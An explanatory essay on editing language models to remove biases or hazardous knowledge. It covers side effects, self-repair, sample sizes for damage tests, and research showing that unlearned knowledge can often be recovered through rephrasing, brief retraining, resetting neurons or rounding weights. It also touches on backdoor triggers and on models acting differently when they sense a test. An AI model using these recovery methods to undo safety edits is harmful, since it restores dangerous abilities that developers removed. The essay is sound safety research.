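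In GPT-2 small, each MLP neuron has 768 incoming and 768 outgoing weights, and deleting the neuron removes the effect of them all. Deleting only a few of these weights might disable what the model uses for Python and leave the neuron's other functions intact.

The evidence is thin, however. The researchers gave no figures for the comparison and listed both approaches among their failed methods, because ordinary gradient training was better at finding what to change. Their final method, MUDMAN, therefore uses gradients. It gets its precision by blocking changes to individual weights when those changes would harm other abilities.

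### Comparing LOCUS with the Perl study

LOCUS kept about 95% of general performance, while none of the methods in the Perl study met all the requirements. Both results can be right because the tests were different. Proud and Fram did not include LOCUS in the Perl study, and Das and Roy, who tested LOCUS, did not try to remove a programming skill.

| | LOCUS | Perl study |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Recognising correct answers about hazardous subjects | Writing programs that work |
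| Neighbours tested | General knowledge and other hazardous subjects | Python and Bash |
| Damage limit | None fixed in advance | Fixed for each language and for ordinary text |
| Retraining data | 100 examples | As few as 8 examples |

The biggest difference is between the targets, factual knowledge and programming. A multiple-choice score can decline gradually as a model loses one fact after another. A program usually needs every line to be right, so a small increase in errors per line can make most programs fail. As an invented example, if errors are independent and a model gets each line right 99% of the time, about 82% of its 20-line programs work. At 95% per line, only about 36% do. A moderate change inside a model could therefore cause a steep fall in working code.

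The two studies also limited damage differently. Among the settings that achieved at least 90% of the greatest removal, Das and Roy chose those that preserved the most general ability, but the damage could still be unacceptable. In Qwen3-8B, the model used in both studies, LOCUS raised perplexity on ordinary text from 8.42 to 8.91, an increase of 0.057 nats. Proud and Fram allowed 0.05. The studies used different text, so the comparison is rough, but LOCUS might have narrowly failed Proud and Fram's test even before anyone checked a close neighbour.

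The recovery results agree more than the headline claims suggest. Retraining restored about three-quarters of the biology accuracy that LOCUS had removed from Qwen3-8B, and at least half of the Perl performance lost in each clean single-layer run. Das and Roy claim only that LOCUS delays recovery compared with other methods, whereas Proud and Fram asked whether an edit could withstand an attack.

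Many dangerous tasks involve a long chain of steps, and Proud and Fram now plan to try breaking the links between steps instead of erasing the facts behind each one. They suggest that this may do less harm, because people may need those facts for legitimate work. WMDP would be a poor test of such an edit, because a model could still answer every question about the individual steps after losing the ability to carry out the whole task.

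## Measuring what the edit does to other behaviour

Proud and Fram could reject edits that removed the model's ability in Perl but also damaged its ability in Bash, because they had decided beforehand to test Bash. An edit can affect behaviour far from its target, and the damage goes unnoticed if nobody tests that behaviour.

Most components contribute to more than one task, as the "John" neuron does. An edit also changes the input to every later layer, so unedited heads and MLPs produce different outputs. These changes are hardest to predict when the edit pushes activations out of their usual range. Other components can also compensate for some of what the edit removed, which makes the edit look less disruptive than it was.

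### Why switching off one part understates its role

This last effect is called the hydra effect, or self-repair. Researchers first noticed it in GPT-2 small, where "backup" heads took over when other heads were disabled. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) then measured it in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter model and 1,209 prompts about facts. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on a different prompt. When they did this to a middle layer, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the score that the model's top answer would otherwise have lost. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the layer's original contribution explained 92% of the variance in how much the later layers compensated.

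Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single heads, in several model families and on ordinary text. They define it as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{score} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

Suppose a head adds 0.5 directly to the score of the correct next token, but switching it off lowers the score by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5), or 0.3. An engineer who relied on the ablation alone would underestimate the head's direct contribution by more than half. The amount of repair varied widely between prompts, and switching off a head sometimes improved the prediction.

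Some of the repair occurs because a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before computing the final scores. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the division makes everything left in it count for more. If the correct token has a score of 15 and the stream shrinks by 2%, the score rises by about 0.3, which would explain all the repair in the example. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism accounts for up to about 30% of the repair on average, but they consider the figure rough.

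They also found neurons that partly cancel an earlier head's output. If a head adds 1 point to the score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair had a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this kind of cancellation is the general rule. They had four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the verdict. The researchers varied the strength of these neurons' signal, λ, from 1 (normal) through 0 (no signal) to −1 (reversed), and measured how much other parts of the model contributed to the correct verdict:

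$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here "own" is what a part contributes when the signal is absent, and γ is how strongly it responds to the signal. With invented values of 1 for "own" and −3 for γ, the part contributes −2 in the normal model and +1 once the signal is gone. The contribution rises only because the part has stopped opposing the signal, although it seems to be compensating for the loss. Of the 81 parts that the signal could reach, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those opposed the signal. The researchers had picked parts that visibly promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the proportion may differ elsewhere.

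Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, show how much a test of one set of attention heads can miss. GPT-2 small completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and three heads produce much of its preference for that name. The margin between the two names was originally 2.57, and removing the three heads changed it by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensated. Removing all eleven did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

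To find the backup heads, the researchers measured the effect of removing each remaining head twice, once with the three main heads working and once with them switched off. They then ranked the heads by how much the effect grew when the main heads were off. This method ranked a true backup above a non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best attribution method applied to the intact model.

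The damage from two edits can be greater than the sum of the damage from each. An edit against gender bias might seem harmless because backup components compensate for the ones it disables, until a later edit against racial bias disables the backups. An engineer therefore has to test the model with all its edits in place.

### Side effects of changing facts

Researchers who edit facts in models had already found similar problems. When a method such as ROME overwrites a fact, the facts that follow from it should change too. If an edit moves the Space Needle to Paris, the model should also give its ticket prices in euros. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced a test of such consequences with 5,000 edits. According to the survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), methods that change the weights scored below 50% on it, and stating the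 new fact in the prompt worked better. Larger models did better, while edits to prominent subjects such as Paris were more likely to cause logical errors.

Damage also builds up over many edits. *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (2025) cites earlier work which found that editing at scale leads to "gradual and catastrophic forgetting". A developer who repairs a model repeatedly should therefore compare each new version with the original, not just the previous one, because the loss from each edit could be acceptable while the total keeps growing.

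Researchers were still working on these problems in 2026. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) tries to predict which other facts an edit will disturb from how entangled the facts' representations are. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) accounts for neighbouring facts when making the edit.

### When one bias falls and another rises

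*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) reports the broadest measurements of side effects in debiasing. The study applied four methods to ten models with up to 7 billion parameters. Each intervention targeted bias about gender, race, religion or profession, and was then tested on all four. Two of the methods project out a bias direction, one in a single layer and the other in the last five layers. The third edits the weights, and the fourth adds an instruction to the prompt.

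Their main measure, from the StereoSet test, combines coherence and bias:

$$\text{ICAT} = \text{LMS} \times \frac{\min(\text{SS},\, 100-\text{SS})}{50}$$

The language modelling score (LMS) is how often the model prefers a sensible continuation to an unrelated one, ideally 100% of the time. The stereotype score (SS) is how often it prefers a stereotype to its opposite, ideally 50% of the time. The combined score improved significantly for the targeted bias in only 20.6% of the 160 experiments. It worsened significantly in 31.5% of the checks on other biases. Targeting race, for example, lowered the score for professions by 3.2 points on average.

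These results may overstate the harm from a more careful edit. Chand and colleagues computed each bias direction from the final layer and then removed it from other layers, where the bias may lie along a different direction. Projection also often failed to reduce the targeted stereotype score, which fell in just 35% of runs with projection in one layer and 42.5% with projection in five. Editing the weights reduced the score in 72.5% of runs, but its effects varied most.

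The combined score can also hide damage. A model with an LMS of 90 and an SS of 60 scores 72. If an edit removes the bias completely but lowers the LMS to 72, the score is still 72. In one apparent success from the experiments, an edit reduced a bias it had not targeted but also lowered the LMS by more than 20%.

Averages over different kinds of question can mislead in the same way. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to show less gender bias, without editing particular circuits. They then tested the models for nine kinds of bias with BBQ. Overall accuracy rose for every kind in every model. But on questions about physical appearance where the text gives no answer, accuracy fell significantly in all three models. Large gains on questions where the text does give an answer hid this loss. Part of Mistral 7B's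 overall gain came from learning to reply in the required format.

Side effects can also be good. In *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026), debiasing three small BERT-type models for gender and race also improved their scores for nationality, religion, physical appearance and socioeconomic status. In one of them, TinyBERT, the preference for stereotypes fell from 58% to 46%, overshooting the neutral 50%.

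An edit can also change truthfulness and refusals. Most of the evidence comes from steering, which adds a multiple of a direction to the model's activations. *SteeringSafety* (2025) found that steering against bias unpredictably changed how often two models made up facts, but did little to reduce the bias. Suppressing refusals made models more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with users to please them. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), steering against sycophancy also made a model agree less with correct statements.

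An engineer can't predict these effects just by checking whether two directions are similar. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three open models. Similarity between directions explained at most 23% of the effects. In some cases, steering behaviour A strengthened behaviour B, but steering B weakened A. The researchers predicted many side effects with a different method, which could help an engineer decide what to test first.

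### What multiple-choice tests miss

Many of the tests so far are multiple choice, and such a test may compare only the probabilities the model gives to the option letters. Suppose an edited model gives 2% probability to the correct letter, 1% to each of the other three, and 95% to a meaningless symbol. The test marks the answer correct, although the model would write nonsense if it replied freely. A one-letter answer also can't show whether the model repeats itself or becomes incoherent after several sentences.

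In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger, in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They steered the models along a direction built from a few general questions, which worked no better than random directions. No single setting disabled the backdoor in every model of a family without breaking at least one of them. They warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to written answers. The RMU edit to Llama, for example, hardly changed its MMLU score but left its writing in fragments.

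Multiple-choice tests can also exaggerate an edit's intended effect. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compared how steering affected models' choices between two lettered options with how it affected 918 written answers. Steering towards refusal clearly changed which letter the models chose, but had no clear effect on whether they refused in writing. A developer who relied on multiple-choice tests could therefore overestimate an edit's benefit and underestimate its side effects.

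### A set of damage tests

It makes sense to test the abilities closest to the target first, because a failure there can rule out an edit before running the tests that take more resources. The table shows how the tests apply to two examples.

| Test | CV screener edited to ignore gender | Model edited to lose hazardous virology |
|---|---|---|
| Close neighbours | Compares experience correctly and resolves pronouns | Answers ordinary virology and immunology questions |
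| General ability | General knowledge and prediction error on ordinary text | The same |
| Free writing | Writes accurate, complete assessments of applicants | Explains how a vaccine works |
| Results by subgroup | Gaps by race, age and disability, and accuracy for each profession | Accuracy for each branch of biology and each language |
| Safety behaviour | Rejects false claims and requests for applicants' private data | Refuses other dangerous requests and answers harmless ones |

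General tests can't replace tests of behaviours closely related to the edited one, since a model could lose the ability to write Bash while its MMLU score barely changes. General tests are still necessary because some edits do lower general knowledge, as affine editing did in Gemma-3. For free-form writing, people or a second model should compare answers from the original and edited models without knowing which model wrote which, and look for missing facts as well as broken sentences.

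The subgroup results need separate figures for clear and ambiguous cases, because an average would have hidden the loss that Paraschou and colleagues found. An average over professions could likewise hide prior collapse. Safety tests need both requests the model should refuse and requests it should answer, since a model that refuses everything would pass the first kind. To test truthfulness, the engineer can pair correct statements with false ones and check that the model agrees only with the correct ones.

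The tests should cover several strengths of the edit, because an edit may cause damage at every strength where it is useful. The forum post *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* describes an ablation in Qwen2.5-7B that began to harm normal performance before it had much effect on the backdoor.

### How many questions a test needs

A small loss is easy to miss by chance. Suppose the original model answers 80% of questions correctly and the edited version 79%. If each version answers its own random sample, the number of questions needed per version is

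$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,\big[p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)\big]}{(p_0 - p_1)^2}$$

Here $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the two accuracies. Setting $z_{\alpha/2}$ to 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and setting $z_\beta$ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. The result is

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.1600 + 0.1659)}{0.01^2} \approx 25{,}600$$

Detecting a half-point drop would take about 100,000 questions per version. *evalci* (2026) notes that on a benchmark with a few thousand questions, even a 2-point gap is often within the noise.

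The number falls sharply if both versions answer the same questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this paired comparison because two models tend to find the same questions hard, and the differences in difficulty then cancel out. An edited model is usually close to the original, so the benefit should be large. If $d$ is the share of questions that exactly one version gets right, the number needed is

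$$n_{\text{paired}} = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,\big[d - (p_0 - p_1)^2\big]}{(p_0 - p_1)^2}$$

Suppose the edit turns 3% of answers from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right. Then $d$ is 0.05 and about 3,900 questions are enough. If the edit changes twice as many answers for the same net loss, $d$ is 0.10 and the engineer needs about 7,800.

McNemar's test, which Paraschou and colleagues used, analyses such paired results. With $b$ answers that improved and $c$ that got worse, it computes

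$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

On 4,000 questions with the same rates of change, 80 answers improve and 120 get worse, so $\chi^2$ is 8. A difference this large would arise by chance about 1 time in 200. The same two accuracies, 80% and 79%, would not differ significantly in an unpaired comparison.

These calculations assume that the questions are independent. Five wordings of one question, or one CV under four names, carry less information than the same number of unrelated items. Miller found that allowing for related questions can triple the standard error, in which case a test would need nine times as many questions for the same precision. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles this by resampling whole questions together with all their paraphrases. It also cites a finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60%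 too small.

A result that isn't significant doesn't prove that an edit is harmless. Suppose the engineer has set a damage limit of 1 point, and 4,000 paired questions show a loss of 0.5 points. With $d$ at 0.05, the 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of 0.2 to a loss of 1.2. The loss isn't significant, but it could still exceed the limit. To show that the edit stays within the limit, the engineer needs enough questions to bring the whole interval below a loss of 1 point.

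Each subgroup needs a large enough sample of its own. Chand and colleagues had only 78 test items on religion, which gives a margin of error of about 11 points for a stereotype score near 50%. Testing many subgroups, like testing many features, also produces false alarms. Paraschou and colleagues found a loss on questions about disability that was significant at the 5% level in one model, which could be a false alarm. The loss on physical appearance is much more convincing, because it was significant at the 0.1% level in all three models.

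## Testing whether the target is gone or only hidden

An edited model can pass every damage test, score 25% on WMDP and still contain the knowledge its developer wanted to remove. The low score doesn't show whether the edit deleted the knowledge from the weights or only stopped the model from using it to answer.

Blocking can be enough for a model that people reach only through a company's website, provided the block works however they phrase their requests. It is not enough when other people have the weights, because undoing a block takes far less training than teaching a subject from scratch. Someone might also undo a block by accident, for example when a hospital fine-tunes the model on its own notes or a developer compresses it to save memory.

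Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give an exact definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose it had been 1949, and a developer had trained a model on texts with that date and then made the model unlearn it. If unlearning truly removes the date, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way from those of a model that started with 1948. In symbols,

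$$I\big(U(\theta),\,Y\big) = 0$$

where $U(\theta)$ is the set of weights after unlearning, $Y$ is the correct answer, and $I$ is their mutual information, meaning how much one reveals about the other. With two equally likely answers, weights that always give away the right one carry 1 bit of information about it. Weights that let someone infer it 80% of the time carry at least 0.28 bits.

Nobody can calculate whether an edit has removed knowledge from a real language model, so researchers try to bring the knowledge back instead. If they succeed without supplying that knowledge themselves, the edit had only hidden it.

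### Bias that survived in word vectors

Bias researchers met this problem before large language models existed. Older language software represented each word by one fixed list of numbers, called a word vector, and developers tried to remove gender from the vectors of words such as "nurse". *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) examined two of these methods. Both greatly reduced the bias as their designers had measured it, but the distances between the supposedly neutral words still reflected gender, and Gonen and Goldberg could recover the bias from them.

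A small invented example shows how this can happen. The first number in each vector is the word's position along the gender direction.

| Word | Before debiasing | After debiasing |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.8, 0.9, 0.1) | (0, 0.9, 0.1) |
| receptionist | (0.7, 0.8, 0.2) | (0, 0.8, 0.2) |
| engineer | (−0.8, 0.1, 0.9) | (0, 0.1, 0.9) |
| carpenter | (−0.7, 0.2, 0.8) | (0, 0.2, 0.8) |

All four words are now neutral along the gender direction, but "nurse" is still 0.14 from "receptionist" and 1.13 from "engineer". A program that sorts words by distance would therefore put the four words into the same two groups as before.

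An affine edit to a CV screener can leave similar traces of gender, which do harm only if a later part of the model uses them. An engineer can check whether the information remains by training a classifier to predict gender from the edited activations, but needs matched pairs of applicants to test whether it affects decisions.

### Asking in a different way

The easiest recovery test is to change the question. In Proud and Fram's geography test, described earlier, two edited models refused every direct question. But when a smaller model supplied a list of candidate answers that included the true one, the edited models still picked it 90.8% of the time.

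As a caveat, Proud and Fram report that the edited models picked the true answer for 83.7% of all 159 questions, including those where it was missing from the list, while the small model's most frequent answer was right for 85.2%. These figures imply that the list included the true answer for about 92% of the questions, and that the small model's most frequent answer was right for about 92% of those. An attacker could therefore have done just as well with the small model alone. The researchers had also looked at some of the 159 facts while designing the experiment.

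Facts also survived RMU. After the eight deepest of 24 RMU edits, the models ranked the right completion first only 47 to 60% of the time. But ranking the candidates by the probability of "Yes" put the true answer first for every fact in all eight runs. These edits did not fully hide the facts, even though all 24 exceeded the limits on damage and were too harmful to use.

Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a similar gap in a controlled study. Standard tests suggested that models had forgotten the information, but different questions and strategic prompts brought some of it back. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reports that the researchers recovered facts in up to 84.3% of tests. That is the highest rate they found, so it doesn't show how often facts can typically be recovered.

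Such tests can also distinguish between methods that look alike in a standard test. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) applied five unlearning methods to the hazardous biology in WMDP. They questioned each edited model directly, then repeated the questions with various added texts and attack prompts and recorded the highest score. They also tested the models on 100 safe questions in closely related areas of biology. The table shows their results for Llama-3-8B.

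| Method | Direct questions (%) | Highest score after recovery attempts (%) | Related safe questions (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 69.1 | – | 100 | 60.1 |
| RMU | 25.0 | 28.1 | 26 | 40.2 |
| ELM | 33.2 | 49.1 | 48 | 53.9 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 54.2 | 36 | 49.0 |
| SimNPO | 26.1 | 60.1 | 29 | 37.1 |
| OrthoGrad | 27.4 | 62.5 | 38 | 53.8 |

RMU and SimNPO are 1 point apart on direct questions but 32 points apart after the recovery attempts. Recording the highest of several scores exaggerates recovery slightly, because some attempts do well by chance, but this effect is far smaller than 32 points.

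RMU's resistance to recovery is less impressive because RMU also lowered accuracy on the safe questions. The edited Llama model scored 26% on them, about what guessing would give, so it may have resisted recovery because it could no longer handle biology at all. In Zephyr-7B, RMU hardly changed the MMLU score, and the recovery attempts raised the hazardous score only from 31.7% to 36.4%, but accuracy on the safe questions fell from 98% to 47%.

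### What the neurons show in 23 edited models

A researcher with the weights can look directly for knowledge that remains in the model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, studied public models that other groups had trained to forget WMDP's cybersecurity material. They compared each neuron with the same neuron in the original model and concluded that most of the methods seem to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

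凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives figures for 23 models. Some scored close to 25% on the usual test, in which the model picks a letter from A to D. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probability each model gave to the full text of each answer. For 14 of the 23, the right answer was still the most probable on most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning. Some of this might be because right answers sound more plausible than wrong ones. To measure how much, researchers would need the same figure for a model that had never read about cybersecurity.

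The study describes two ways unlearning hides the answers. In the first, cybersecurity text disrupts the model's computations. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor, with the topic as the trigger. On other topics, the model works normally. The methods with the lowest scores on the usual test work this way.

For two of the methods, K-FADE and CUT, the disturbance shifted the activations along one main direction. When the researchers removed that shift, the share of questions on which the right answer came first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%. Before this repair, both methods would have counted as successful on both the full-text and lettered tests. The nine models outside the group of 14 may therefore still have the knowledge.

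The second way is to suppress the answer in the late layers, as gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR do. The right answer seems to form partway through the network, and layers near the output then suppress it. Training achieves this by strengthening neurons that are active on all kinds of text, usually by a factor of 3 to 50 and in TAR by up to several hundred. In several models, resetting a few dozen of the roughly 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning made some of the suppressed answers rank first again.

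The two mechanisms need different checks. Researchers should be able to detect late suppression by reading the model's likely answer off the middle layers. That wouldn't work for a disturbance that starts earlier, because the answer never forms, so researchers have to undo the disturbance first.

### Networks small enough to read

In a large model, researchers have to infer from such experiments that knowledge has survived. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) used two-layer networks whose knowledge they could read from the weights. They trained each network to detect whether its input satisfied any of several logical clauses, such as "variables 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all true". Each clause stands for one concept, and particular neurons have visibly larger weights for that clause's variables.

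The researchers used three methods to make the networks stop detecting one clause while still detecting the others. Gradient ascent trains the network to do worse on the unwanted clause. The task vector method trains a copy of the network to do better on that clause, then changes the original's weights in the opposite direction to the copy's changes. Distillation trains a new network to imitate the old one, using only examples of the clauses it should still detect.

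They then retrained the edited networks for up to 60 passes through the data and counted how many passes the networks took to detect the erased clause 80% of the time. In the second column, 0 means the weights for the clause still pointed in their original direction, and 1 means the old and new directions were unrelated.

| Method | Change in the clause's weights | Passes to recover, retrained on the erased clause | Passes to recover, retrained only on other clauses |
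|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 7 | 37, but 54% of runs never recovered |
| Task vector | 0.004 | 10 | 14, but 17% of runs never recovered |
| Distillation | 1.013 | 17 | No run recovered |

After the first two methods, the network failed to detect the clause although its encoding was almost unchanged. Retraining could restore detection without any examples of the clause. To explain this, Kodama and colleagues compared the direction in which the weights moved during retraining with the direction of the original edit. For a clause with four variables, a random direction would have an average overlap with the edit's direction of about 0.42, where 1 means that the two are parallel. For the task vector method, the measured averages were between 0.91 and 1.00, so retraining on the other clauses had moved the weights back along nearly the same path.

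Distillation differs because the new network never learned the clause. Even when the retraining data included all the clauses, no distilled network recovered the erased one within 60 passes. Doing the same for a language model would mean training another whole model, which editing is meant to avoid. It is also uncertain how far results from a two-layer network apply to one with dozens of layers.

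### Brief retraining

Retraining a language model on the facts it unlearned shows little about whether they were only hidden, because the model might learn them again. To avoid this problem, Deeb and Roger make the model unlearn facts that can't be worked out from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They divide these facts into five groups of 157, retrain the model on four groups and test it on the fifth. Any improvement on the fifth group must come from knowledge that was already in the weights.

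They tested three methods on Llama 3 8B: RMU, a version of gradient ascent that also protects ordinary text, and training on wrong answers. They considered only edits that cost the model at most 5% of its accuracy on material it was supposed to keep. Their measure is

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

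on the fifth group. It was above 88% for every method, whether the facts were years of historical events, general knowledge from MMLU or hazardous knowledge from WMDP.

A recovery rate of 88% overstates how much of the loss came back, because guessing also earns points. Suppose the original model scores 80% on four-way questions. A model with no knowledge left would score 25% by guessing, which is a recovery rate of 31%. At a recovery rate of 88%, the model scores 70.4%, which is about 83% of the way from guessing to the original score, so it still has most of the knowledge.

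On the historical events, Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until accuracy on the retained material fell to 25%. Even then, retraining brought back much of the forgotten knowledge.

The result was different for facts the researchers had taught the model themselves. They invented people with random birth years, fine-tuned the model on those birth years, and then made it unlearn them. The recovery rate stayed high after RMU but was below 35% after the other two methods, which is close to what guessing would give. As a control, they retrained a model that had never seen the birth years on four of the five groups. It scored at most 31.2% on the fifth, which confirmed that the retraining didn't give the answers away.

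Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts shallowly, which makes them easier to reverse, although they tried only one such data set. If they are right, experiments with planted facts may make unlearning look more durable than it is. That would affect the studies described earlier that planted facts about fictitious authors and invented people to test whether editing the right location helps.

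This test doesn't suit skills, as Deeb and Roger point out, because practice on some programming problems helps with others. The Perl experiments are therefore less conclusive. Retraining on eight examples restored at least half of the lost performance in all five cleanly edited models. If an edit had cut the number of working programs from 124 to 54, retraining would have restored at least 35 of them. Eight examples could hardly teach a language from nothing, so much of the skill had probably survived. But the models still knew Python and Bash, which could account for some of the improvement. Retraining a model that had learned Python and Bash but never Perl would show how much of the improvement came from those languages.

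### Changes that disappear in rounding

An edit can also come undone without any retraining, when developers round the weights to 16 bits to publish or run the model. The usual 16-bit format, bf16, can store only certain values, and the gap between them depends on the size of the number. A change survives only if it takes the weight closer to a different storable value. For a weight $w$ that is already in the format, a change that makes it larger disappears if it is smaller than

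$$2^{\lfloor \log_2 |w| \rfloor - 8}$$

In Proud and Fram's example, the weight is about 0.0123 and the limit is 2⁻¹⁵, or roughly 0.00003. The format stores the weight as 0.012329, and the next values up are 0.012390 and 0.012451.

| Change during training | Weight before rounding | Weight after rounding | Change that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.012339 | 0.012329 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 0.012429 | 0.012451 | 0.00012 |

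The smaller change vanishes completely, and rounding makes the larger one slightly bigger.

Early attempts to remove Perl from a model with two methods lowered the probability it assigned to correct Perl code. The drop was between 2.3 and 7.2 times smaller in the saved 16-bit copies than in the edited 32-bit models they were made from. Rounding the weights may not explain the whole difference, because the arithmetic used to run the models also changed. A larger follow-up experiment was inconclusive. *Lost in the bf16 Cast* (2026) found a related effect in ternary models, in which each weight takes one of three values. Exporting these models to the 16-bit format can revert most of the changes made by gentle training.

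Compressing a model further, or quantisation, makes the gaps much wider. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values. If they run from −0.08 to 0.07 in steps of 0.01, an edit that moves a weight from 0.031 to 0.027 has no effect, because both round to 0.03. Proud and Fram cite a 2025 experiment in which 4-bit quantisation restored information that a model had supposedly unlearned. A user who compresses a published model to fit it on a laptop could reverse an edit without knowing it existed.

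Rounding can also cancel recovery. Proud and Fram retrained a model that had lost its ability in Perl, then measured its performance in both formats. After the gentlest retraining on eight examples, 82% of the recovered performance disappeared in 16 bits (95% confidence interval 51 to 107%). Stronger retraining kept almost all of its effect, so the format does not protect against an attacker, who would train harder.

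An engineer can't predict the outcome by counting the weights that rounding changes back. In eight other fine-tuned models, rounding erased 37 to 41% of the individual weight changes, yet the number of responses showing the trained behaviour changed by at most 8 out of 200. The engineer has to save the edited model and test it in the format and software that people will use. For a published model, the tests should cover the common compressed versions.

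### When an attempt at recovery fails

If an attempt to recover the knowledge fails, the knowledge might be gone, or the attempt might have been too weak to bring it back. To find out which, the researcher needs to make the same attempt on a model whose edit is known to be weak. Suppose retraining restores 10% of the lost performance in a newly edited model. If the same retraining restores 85% after the weak edit, the new edit is clearly harder to undo. If it restores only 12% after the weak edit, the researcher has learned almost nothing about the new edit.

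To test whether retraining can expose hidden knowledge, Deeb and Roger taught a model invented birth years by training only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98% correctly. They then suppressed the answers by training only the second half, which left the weights that held the facts unchanged. Accuracy fell to 35%. Retraining on some of the birth years raised accuracy on the others to 83%, which shows that the method can expose knowledge hidden in this way.

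The result can also depend on the retraining settings. RepNoise, a method designed to resist fine-tuning, did so until Deeb and Roger searched a much wider range of settings than they had needed for other methods. With the best settings they found, the protected model scored as well as the original did after fine-tuning. A team that tried only its usual settings might have reported that the knowledge was gone.

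The edited model must also still be able to learn and answer questions in general, because if it can't, every recovery attempt will fail whether or not the target is gone. The Llama model that resisted recovery after RMU is hard to interpret for this reason, given its score on safe biology questions. A useful check is to teach the edited model some new, harmless facts with the same amount of training and compare its progress with the original's.

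Even a strong, well-calibrated attempt to recover hidden knowledge can miss it. Deeb and Roger expect their test to fail if an edit hides each fact in a separate part of the model, because recovering some facts would then not help recover the others.

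## Deciding what a deployment can rest on the edit

No recovery test can prove that an ability is gone, so whoever deploys an edited model has to consider what would happen if the edit failed. The consequences depend on who runs the model and what other people can do to it.

### Who runs the model

When a developer serves a model through its own website, users can change only their requests. They might get past an edit by rephrasing a question or by pasting in a document that supplies the missing knowledge. The developer can log requests, notice a suspicious pattern and withdraw the model the same day. If the developer also sells fine-tuning, customers might retrain the model and restore what the edit disabled.

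A hospital or employer that runs its own copy has less reason to expect an attack. Its main risks are that the edit won't work on its patients or applicants, that the edit will make the model less accurate, and that a routine update will undo the edit. A rejected applicant sees one decision and can't know how the model would have scored the same CV under another name. Someone has to compare many decisions to notice the bias, and usually only the hospital or employer has the records to do so.

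Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can retrain the model in private, and nobody can recall the copies. Government institutes and outside researchers can test the published version, but a bad result comes too late to prevent the release. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes the UK's AI Security Institute, which sees "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" as open models get better at hacking.

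### What companies have disclosed

There appears to be no public account of a company deploying a model after deliberately disabling the circuit behind a bias or a dangerous capability. Some companies may have done so without announcing it, since they publish few details about how they build their models.

The closest public examples had purposes other than repairing a product. In May 2024, as a demonstration, Anthropic briefly let people talk to a version of Claude in which it had turned up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. In 2025, during pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic suppressed directions linked to awareness of being tested, to see whether the model would behave worse without that awareness.

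Companies say more about filtering, which means removing unwanted material before a model trains on it. But O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that developers who mentioned filtering did not say precisely what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the result.

### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their filter first looks for technical terms linked to biological threats. Documents with fewer than two of them, about 92% of the total, go straight into the training data. A small classifier can then review the rest, and the whole process uses less than 1% of the computation needed for training. In the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and discarded every document with two or more of the terms.

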